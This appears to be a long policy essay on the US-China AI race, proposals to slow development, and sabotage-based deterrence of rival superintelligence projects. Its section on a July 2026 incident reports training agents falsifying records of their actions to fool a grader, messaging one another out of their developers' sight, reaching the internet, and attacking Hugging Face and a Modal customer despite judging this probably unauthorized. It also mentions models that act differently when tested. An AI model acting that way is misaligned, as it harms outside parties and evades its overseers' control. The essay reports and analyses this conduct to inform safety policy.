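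Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack to stop a rival's project. Officials tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction, and neither China nor the United States seems likely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. That could change if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves. Disbelief is also dangerous, because a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously won't guard against losing control of it.

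Evidence about the likelihood of losing control of AI remains weak. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. These answers are guesses about something nobody has observed, and such systems might still be too weak to do much harm. A more concrete worry is that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior, which makes a good test result weaker evidence that a model will behave well in use.

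Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's plan to build a long lead and use part of it to work on safety. They point out that the plan works only if China does not attack while the United States pulls ahead, Washington can then impose its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses, and the American government uses the lead for safety. The Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Trump's June memorandum, which requires national security agencies to use steerable and controllable systems, is a partial exception. But it covers the AI that agencies adopt and does not make companies slow down to develop it safely.

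### How a race would weaken safety work

Developers in a hurry may test less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race would damage safety work even if developers kept testing as much as before. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable system a developer has built with the most capable one it could build or use safely. The developer is safe as long as the first stays below the second. Tests help it estimate both levels, but a warning is useful only if the developer can then stop. In a race it can't easily stop, so much of the value of testing is lost.

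Supporters of speed have a good counterargument that safety researchers need powerful models, because results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones and strong systems can help with the research. If so, slowing frontier development also slows safety work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer by supposing that a race doubles the speed of development. A model that would have been the best available for six months is now the best for three. Researchers have half as long to study each generation, and to use it as an assistant, before a more dangerous one arrives. They therefore do less safety work before AI reaches any given level of capability, unless the country also puts far more people and compute into safety. Competition discourages this, because the same staff and chips could be used to make the next model stronger.

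A race would also encourage secrecy. A laboratory that fears being copied will publish less, so outside researchers have less to check and the public has less to debate. American and Chinese researchers would find it harder to work together on safety. Disagreements about risk also become more dangerous, because if several developers judge separately whether a system is safe to build, the most optimistic one goes ahead, and everyone else bears the consequences if it is wrong.

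Better engineering cannot solve all of these problems. Besides takeover by a misaligned system, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four ways AI could cause a catastrophe:

- Someone uses an obedient system to seize power or do great harm.
- A country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions wears society down until it collapses.
- Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because those that don't fall behind, until people no longer have real control.

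Perfect alignment would not by itself prevent any of the four. Preventing them takes laws, treaties and new habits, which societies develop slowly. When AI progress speeds up, legislatures do not speed up nearly as much.

These are arguments about incentives, and none of the three papers measures how much pressure from a rival reduces a developer's safety work. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is the closest to a test case.

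### What the July 2026 attack shows

The attack on Hugging Face began with smaller breaches in OpenAI's own systems. In May, during training, an agent left a note on a server that agents used to install software, asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but some learned to use the server to exchange messages and then to reach the internet.

A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. By July 4 the agents had overloaded the server. The next day the security team opened an investigation and blocked a known way in, and it later rebuilt the server. Cybersecurity tests then resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the response did not realize how significant the messages were. Agents had a new message board running by the evening of July 8.

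Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed an automated grader would also check how they had found the answers. They looked for ways to fool the grader, including falsifying the records of their actions, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. On the way, they broke into a customer's application at another company, Modal. Some agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was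 probably unauthorized but went ahead. OpenAI's grader never checked how the agents had found their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that AI agents can break out of a test, cooperate against their developer's instructions and harm outsiders without human direction. It happened at a leading company in the leading country, which weakens the idea that loss of control is mainly a danger from careless rivals. OpenAI also resumed testing before it understood what had gone wrong, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and now accepts that keeping safeguards ahead of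 the risks may mean "pacing capabilities when needed".

The attack is weaker evidence that humans could permanently lose control. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI stopped them. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI had also reduced its safeguards for these tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Better security might have prevented this attack, although researchers told Axios that security alone will not prevent similar ones as agents improve.

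It is even weaker as evidence about racing. OpenAI names four patterns that contributed to the attack: cheating to earn rewards, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. All four are behaviors of the models. OpenAI does not list competition with other companies or with China, though a company has little reason to blame its own haste. Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether competition contributed, because OpenAI's internal investigation and the earlier incidents in training were outside the scope of their work. They also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and those agents were often unreliable.

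Nobody has shown that OpenAI would have avoided the attack by moving more slowly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents. Investigators with enough access could also ask why OpenAI resumed testing when it did and whether a deadline influenced that decision.

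### A ban, a slower pace or caution by one side

People who want AI to slow down disagree about what to ask for. The strictest of the well-known proposals is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

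Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, the statement sets no time limit, so the prohibition could last for decades if scientists remained divided. The prohibition would not apply to current AI products, which makes it less disruptive than it may sound. But the statement does not specify who would enforce it or how anyone would measure consensus. Because there is no agreed test for superintelligence, a government would have to ban something it can measure, such as training above a certain amount of compute.

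The employees of frontier laboratories who wrote to Washington in July 2026 asked only that the government support an international effort to develop the tools to pace AI. A government with those tools could impose a ban, cap new data centers as Wenger proposes, or leave the tools unused until a dangerous system appeared. This explains how Amodei, who opposes a pause, could sign alongside people who want one.

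A country or company can also be careful without waiting for anyone else. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with safety research that one country does alone and then shares. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.

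A country that shares safety research gives up little of its lead, but it may give up some. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research, and it also made chatbots far more useful. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably would also help a rival's army.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on AI development could hold forever, because better algorithms should eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A joint slowdown would then mainly give researchers time, and its value would depend on whether they used that time to solve the alignment problem.

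### If only one side slows down

The most serious objection is that a country that holds back alone gives its rival the lead and still faces the danger of the rival's AI. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which will end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that thinks only of national survival considers those outcomes equally bad, so it will choose the 10 percent chance of disaster from building over the 20 percent chance from holding back.

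They reply that the 20 percent is not fixed. If an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, the same government would hold back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each side prefers joint restraint to anything else, but will race if it expects the other to. Supporters of racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

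Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how one situation can turn into the other. They score each outcome from one country's point of view and revise the scores as their argument proceeds.

| Outcome for the country | Supporters of racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
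| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers of a race make mutual racing worse, but each country would still race, because racing alone (4) is better than joint restraint (3) and mutual racing (1) is better than holding back while the other races (0). The temptation goes away only if racing alone is no longer better than joint restraint. The case for cooperation therefore depends on the dangers of a race and also on either doubts about decisive advantage or large benefits from cooperating.

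The scores are meant only to rank the outcomes. If they were real quantities, holding back would be the better choice in the last column whenever a country thought its rival was more than one-third likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman use different illustrative scores (10, 2, 1 and 0, in the order of the table), which lower that threshold to one-ninth. With either set, a country could cooperate without complete trust, but how much trust it needs depends on values nobody has measured.

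If a rival is certain to race, racing is still the better choice in the last column. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, partly because human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, and that difference could change the ranking. They argue that no rival is certain to race. Racing gives a rival a reason to follow, and a country that holds back can still use sanctions, monitoring or threats to discourage its rival from racing. Like Rendall and colleagues, they also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now.

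This answer requires both governments to fear loss of control. Trump dismisses the alarm, and a president who does that will judge the choice by the first column of the table, where racing is always better. Chinese leaders who know his view have good reason to doubt that he would keep an agreement. Clear evidence of danger could change both governments' calculations, which is one reason independent investigations of incidents matter for diplomacy as well as engineering.

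The objection also applies much more strongly to slowing down alone than to offering to slow down if China does the same. The United States could make that offer and keep developing AI until the two sides had agreed on limits and on how to check them. If China refused, the United States would have lost little of its lead.

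## The case for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the United States and China each deter the other from making a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its data centers. They think each country can stop the other without its consent, which an offer to slow down together would require, because advanced AI depends on data centers that a hostile state could hack or bomb.

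Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt had chaired the national security commission on AI. Wang ran Scale AI, a data company with military customers, and two months earlier had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. All three rejected the USCC's proposed Manhattan Project for AGI because they thought it assumed that China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of an American accident, without trying to stop the project.

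### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, expect states to see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to their survival, whether the project succeeds or loses control of the AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

Sabotage could start quietly and become more violent if the early attempts failed:

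1. Spies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage a training run, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data center's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles or drones destroy the data center.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, or starts a wider conflict.

Proponents of this strategy expect that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign laboratories or prepare cyberattacks, since that is already their job. The largest data centers give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, out of reach of missiles. A powerful state could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

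In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. He wanted force to uphold an agreement, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage can deter rivals before any agreement exists.

To keep the standoff stable, they also say governments should tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate. Governments should build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, so that a rival does not mistake a commercial chatbot for an attempt to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn against protecting a project so heavily that a rival would see the protection as a drastic escalation. They want the arrangement to last for some years, until states can replace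 it with one that is easier to verify.

Besides deterrence, the strategy has two other parts, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping AI that could help design a pathogen or attack a power grid away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, and laboratories would guard their models against theft and train them to refuse dangerous requests. To stay competitive, the United States would make more chips at home, since a war over Taiwan could cut off its supply. It would also secure its own supply of drones and bring AI into its armed forces. The strategy would therefore let the United States and China go on competing in almost everything short of a bid for superintelligence.

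Nonproliferation and deterrence partly conflict, because a laboratory that can keep criminals from copying its model is also harder for a foreign intelligence agency to sabotage. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want American laboratories to be as secure as possible against China. That security would weaken the mutual vulnerability that deterrence by sabotage depends on.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

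The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The two kinds of deterrence differ in several ways.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's cities and forces | To disable the AI project, with wider attacks if that fails |
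| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How it detects a violation | Satellites and radar show missile launches within minutes | Spies or inspectors judge what is happening inside data centers |
| Where the red line lies | At the launch of nuclear weapons | At fully automated AI research, or some earlier stage |
| Whether damage is assured | Almost certain, because enough weapons survive a first strike | Uncertain, because the project may recover or continue elsewhere |

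In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable. They find four missing for AI: a clear red line, visible violations, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They doubt that the other three hold, because a state might lose its ability to retaliate, its attack might fail, and its own AI, unlike a nuclear warhead, might escape its control.

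Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging sabotage by the standards of retaliation. A state that disrupts a project in advance does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. It also does not need to be identified, since a failed training run delays the developer even if the developer never learns who caused it. I think this refutes two of the seven objections.

But acting in advance makes it more important to identify violations correctly. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked before using its weapons, whereas a state that relies on sabotage must judge an unfinished project correctly and act in time. It could start a conflict over a project that would have failed anyway.

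*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because they can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. On that view, the table shows which parts of the proposal would need new solutions, but does not refute it.

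### A red line that nobody can see

Hendrycks has suggested a red line against having thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. He and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most likely route to both dominance and loss of control. The line makes sense because it would still allow today's AI-assisted research.

David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that a foreign government could enforce it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he asks whether the proposal meets seven conditions for successful deterrence:

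- A rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
- The deterring state can monitor the line.
- It can communicate the line clearly.
- The rival believes it is able to carry out its threat.
- The rival believes it is willing to do so.
- The threatened cost exceeds what the rival could gain.
- The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

He thinks the conditions about red lines have the biggest problems. Automation of research advances gradually, so a developer can go from automating 40 percent of its research to 50 percent and then 60 percent without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. A model trained to write software also becomes better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended that. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign spy has less information than they do. By the time research is fully automated, it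 may be too late to respond.

The plan is also partly circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but Abecassis points out that a state needs something like inspections to know when its threat applies. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but the other side would reasonably see that as blackmail.

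Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

The second reply is right about the power grid, where the threshold is vague but everyone would notice a national blackout. Few people outside an AI laboratory, however, would notice that its researchers had stopped making most of the decisions. Amodei described the growing automation of AI research in 2026, and neither government is publicly known to have treated it as a reason for sabotage, which also suggests that the line would be hard to apply.

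Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or gathered in large data centers. Both are easier to see than a change in how researchers work. But enforcing that line would also delay useful AI and make the proposal much more like a joint slowdown backed by force than a way of managing a race.

### Whether an attack would stop the project

Secretly damaging a training run may set a rival back less than expected. Engineers closely track a model's performance during training and save copies along the way, so they can return to one from before the attack. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. An attack on AI chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware owned by different organizations, and operators could shut off the power before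 it spread.

In the simulated crises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in a game. He admits that the sample is small, and games cannot show how well real malware works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to slow progress without stopping it permanently, but they value it because it would slow both sides.

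Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND identify another problem. A country loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers a successful attack. If it has nothing else to lose, it may as well keep going and hope the attack fails.

Some simple algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that stopping is worth nothing to a country, that success is worth *V*, and that sabotage works with probability *s*. Carrying on also costs *C*, which includes wasted money and any damage from attacks. The country will carry on if

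**(1 − *s*) × *V* > *C***

With invented figures of 100 for *V* and 5 for *C*, sabotage has to work more than 95 percent of the time to deter the project. If the attacker also threatens its rival's economy or armed forces and raises *C* to 30, a success rate above 70 percent is enough. An attacker that can't reliably stop the project is therefore under pressure to threaten something worse, which is what Abecassis fears. Strategists call threatening to make an action fail "deterrence by denial" and threatening to hurt whoever takes it "deterrence by punishment". Denial is usually less likely to lead to war.

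The calculation favors the critics less if a country's leaders dislike taking risks or fear losing control of their own system, since either would lower *V* for them. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't deter a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might also choose safer methods if attackers specifically targeted automated research. If it carried on through repeated attacks, other states would learn a good deal about its intentions.

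The benefits of delay also depend on how people use it. Sabotage that delays a project by six months could give researchers time to work on alignment, but it could just as easily persuade the victim's government to move the project to a military site and reduce testing to make up the lost time.

### Whether the threat could start a war

A state that threatens sabotage also has to consider how its victim would retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on a power plant that supplies an American data center could qualify. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this vague American threat as successful deterrence, but it would also deter the sabotage their strategy depends on. China's leaders might decide that American domination, which may never happen, is a smaller risk than nuclear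 war.

Another reason the RAND researchers doubt the threat is that they think neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, a view Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja might answer that an attacker needs to disable only the few sites large enough for a recursion. Whether that would be enough depends on how well a developer could spread its work across smaller sites, which Wildeford and Delaney think is becoming easier.

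If developers protect their projects well against hackers and spies, rivals lose the less escalatory ways to sabotage them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence would then rest on missile strikes alone, an arrangement they call dangerously unstable. A government with only that option would have to choose between doing nothing and openly attacking another nuclear power.

Even if no one adopts this strategy, a state could still start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines whether states might go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI, sums up the paper's answer as yes, if people believe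 in powerful AI.

Clark sees a dilemma in telling leaders how much AI could change the balance of power, because it may help them prepare but may also give them a reason to attack. Deterrence by sabotage has the same difficulty. A government won't bother to threaten a rival's project if it thinks superintelligence is science fiction, but it may do more than damage a training run if it thinks superintelligence will decide the future of the world. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unfounded. Hidden cyberattacks could make this worse, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised.

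Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but blame them on the pursuit of superintelligence. They argue that without agreed steps, a frightened state would act earlier and with less information. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it saw no way to disrupt or steal its rivals' models. Clear warnings and limited sabotage would give it a less drastic option.

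That argument is good only if governments would otherwise attack. American officials had considered an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear weapons program for years, but President Lyndon Johnson decided against it in 1964, weeks before China's first nuclear test. Wildeford and Delaney note that most governments now regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect and want that to change as officials understand the stakes. But making such attacks more acceptable could create the danger Hendrycks and Khoja are trying to manage.

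Their example of preemption is America's campaign against Iran's nuclear program, which they described as ongoing in September 2025. By the end of February 2026, the United States was at war with Iran. This shows that a state can escalate against a country that has no nuclear weapons, though one case can't show that sabotage leads to war. The United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, would have much more reason to stop escalating, but they would also have much more to lose if they didn't.

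Wildeford and Delaney raise the possibility that the United States could refuse to be vulnerable to sabotage by protecting its data centers, hiding its progress and threatening massive retaliation for any attack. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear rules. It would also preserve the chance of an American victory, which some officials would be reluctant to give up.

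Mazarr favors restraint, reassurance and greater resilience over threats of attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the case for resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, written for RAND. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and learn to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of progress. A country that can survive a rival getting AGI first has less reason to start a war to prevent that. Resilience helps little against a superintelligence that escapes control, and it would be hopeless if superintelligence did give its owner overwhelming power. It is more useful if progress is gradual enough for defenses to keep up.

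### Alexandr Wang's essay of November 2026

Wang left Scale AI for Meta in 2025 and now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs. On November 22, 2026, he published an essay on X warning that "superintelligence is arriving", using the word in its strict sense. According to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he thinks developers have probably solved the scientific problems of making AI more capable, and that the remaining work is specialized knowledge, experimentation and "plumbing".

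Wang's main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had found the proof with Claude and announced it two days earlier. It had passed several computer checks, and independent mathematicians told Scientific American that it was almost certainly valid. Wang reasons that models will soon automate AI research because it is much less demanding than such a proof. That is plausible for the theoretical part of the research. But a computer can check a proof, while a new training method may need weeks of expensive experiments to show whether it works.

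Wang finds it hard to imagine that humans could control AI systems that improve themselves without limits. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him saying that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He criticizes colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely, and he wants the whole industry to leave its "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, cited the warning in calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

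Wang had already warned about losing control of AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote. That paper proposes that governments restrain one another with threats, whereas his essay says companies have to choose a different course. *Free Press Journal*'s summary of the essay doesn't mention China or sabotage, and nothing in it withdraws the earlier proposal. The two could fit together, since a company that held back from automated research would give a rival state less reason to attack it.

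Wang asks for less than Ansari does. In a follow-up post the next day, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said that "this path is not inevitable" and defended Meta's record. The company had delayed its Muse model for months and signed the White House accord. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all laboratories to use the "vast majority" of their compute for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

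Limiting the share of compute would be a weak safeguard, because even a small share of a very large company's chips could run many AI researchers. Free Press Journal notes that Wang does not say whether Meta is on the default path. If it is, his 2025 argument implies that China should be preparing to sabotage the laboratory he runs.

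## Who promotes the race argument, and how far the public accepts it

Wang's company was selling data and software to the military when he told Trump in January 2025 that America must win the AI war. Critics of the race argument see many appeals like his. They think the race with China is largely a story that companies tell because it helps them win contracts and avoid regulation.

### Two papers on the race story

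Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, makes this case in "The most dangerous fiction", a 2026 book chapter comparing the rhetoric of a race to superintelligence with the reality in China. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

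In "When the chips are down", an April 2026 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace how technology companies have used the race argument since 2017. They compare the companies' appeals in newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional testimony with the policies and contracts the companies wanted. They find that companies used the same argument to support export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. They also think it has distorted debate in both countries and made cooperation on safety harder. One of the four summarized the research for Transformer, which another of them edits.

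The evidence about what companies said and wanted is good, because most of it is public. Showing that the companies changed policy is much harder. American officials had their own reasons to worry after reading China's 2017 plan, and they might have made many of the same decisions without lobbying.

### Appeals from 2018 to 2026

In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg because the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Zuckerberg called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as facial recognition, but warned that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if lawmakers left them no room to innovate. A news photographer captured his notes, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen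 Chinese companies, for use if a senator proposed a breakup. Transformer points out that two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

Military suppliers wanted a bigger Pentagon budget for AI. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2021, Schmidt's national security commission, many of whose members came from the industry, asked the Pentagon to increase its AI spending fivefold. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. According to Transformer, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million.

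In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, published an essay against AI safety regulation. He called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" and wanted the government to let companies and open-source developers build as fast as they could.

Senators heard similar arguments in AI hearings that year and the next. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), researchers who analyzed those hearings found that industry witnesses linked American values to AI development without restrictions, and that several senators then repeated the link. Sam Altman made it by talking about small businesses, which the researchers find odd because the largest technology companies buy AI start-ups or hire away their founders. The senators' repetition is only weak evidence that the witnesses persuaded them, because many senators had been worried about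 China for years.

Wang's advertisement appeared in *The Washington Post* the day after Trump's inauguration and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Among other things, he wanted the government to spend more on compute and on data, which Scale sold.

Two months later, companies sent the White House their proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted work. It argued that if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not, the race was effectively over. Google made similar requests on both points, and Meta argued that open models would help the United States win. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic asked for tests of whether AI systems threaten national security and for strict controls on chip exports. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. All four companies cited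 competition with China, but each asked for policies that suited its own business.

In spring 2025 the industry wanted Congress to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A trade association called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Altman asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" at a Senate hearing that May.

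By 2026 the campaign had reached social media. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. Some supporters of the industry also suggested that Chinese propaganda was partly behind local opposition to data centers. Experts told Capelouto this was far-fetched, since Chinese state media usually exploit existing American disputes.

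On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg published an essay, "The future is for everyone", that stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The Hindustan Times reported that he also called for lower American barriers to open models on the day Meta released one. Slowing rivals is hard to combine with promoting open models, because Chinese developers can download an open-weight model as easily as American developers can.

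### What a speaker's interest proves

A speaker's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Wang profited from military spending on AI, but China was also modernizing its armed forces. Rendall and colleagues accept that some people who warn of a race probably believe what they say, although others may be exaggerating on purpose.

Many people with no product to sell also hold the view. In his farewell address in January 2025, when he had no further election to win, President Biden warned of a "tech-industrial complex" with too much power, yet insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in AI. His officials told Axios reporters the same thing in private, where they had less reason to say things for show. David Feith, a former Trump administration official at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, worries that AI could strengthen governments that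 concentrate power. Kyle Chan of Brookings doubts that Chinese policymakers are aiming for AGI, but he still told Congress that the United States should respond to China's ambitions with export controls and help for American data centers.

Critics can reply that officials learned the argument from people with a stake in it. Transformer traces the Biden administration's thinking partly to Schmidt, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. But RAND and the Center received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophe rather than profit, though it had once given OpenAI $30 million and had close links to Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Because it has funded both some of the people who spread the argument and some who now criticize it, funding is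 a poor guide to who is right.

Politicians may also gain from talking about China even if they own no shares in AI companies. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

A better test is whether the policy a speaker wants follows from the threat. If China is close behind and willing to steal, American laboratories should guard their models. It is much less obvious that states should therefore have no AI laws, particularly if Alexander is right that modest safety rules shorten the American lead by only a few days. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Amodei wants to keep chips from China so that it falls further behind. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted to sell chips there so that Chinese developers would keep relying on American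 technology. Each man's policy would help his own company. Even if the race is real, at least one of them is wrong about what winning it requires.

The companies that call for slowing down should face the same questions. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* treats their warnings as marketing, since a product that might end civilization sounds very powerful. Karpf pointed out that limits on everyone could also protect Anthropic's position. Leaders have also changed their minds at convenient times. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but once he led a frontier company he became a strong supporter of beating China. In 2023 Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency, in 2025 for rules that would not slow his company, and in September 2026 for a slower pace. The technology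 changed a great deal over those years, so these reversals may be honest.

A company's stated belief is more believable when acting on it costs the company money. Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies in 2025 and estimated the loss at hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Some people who warn about loss of control also have little to gain from doing so. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

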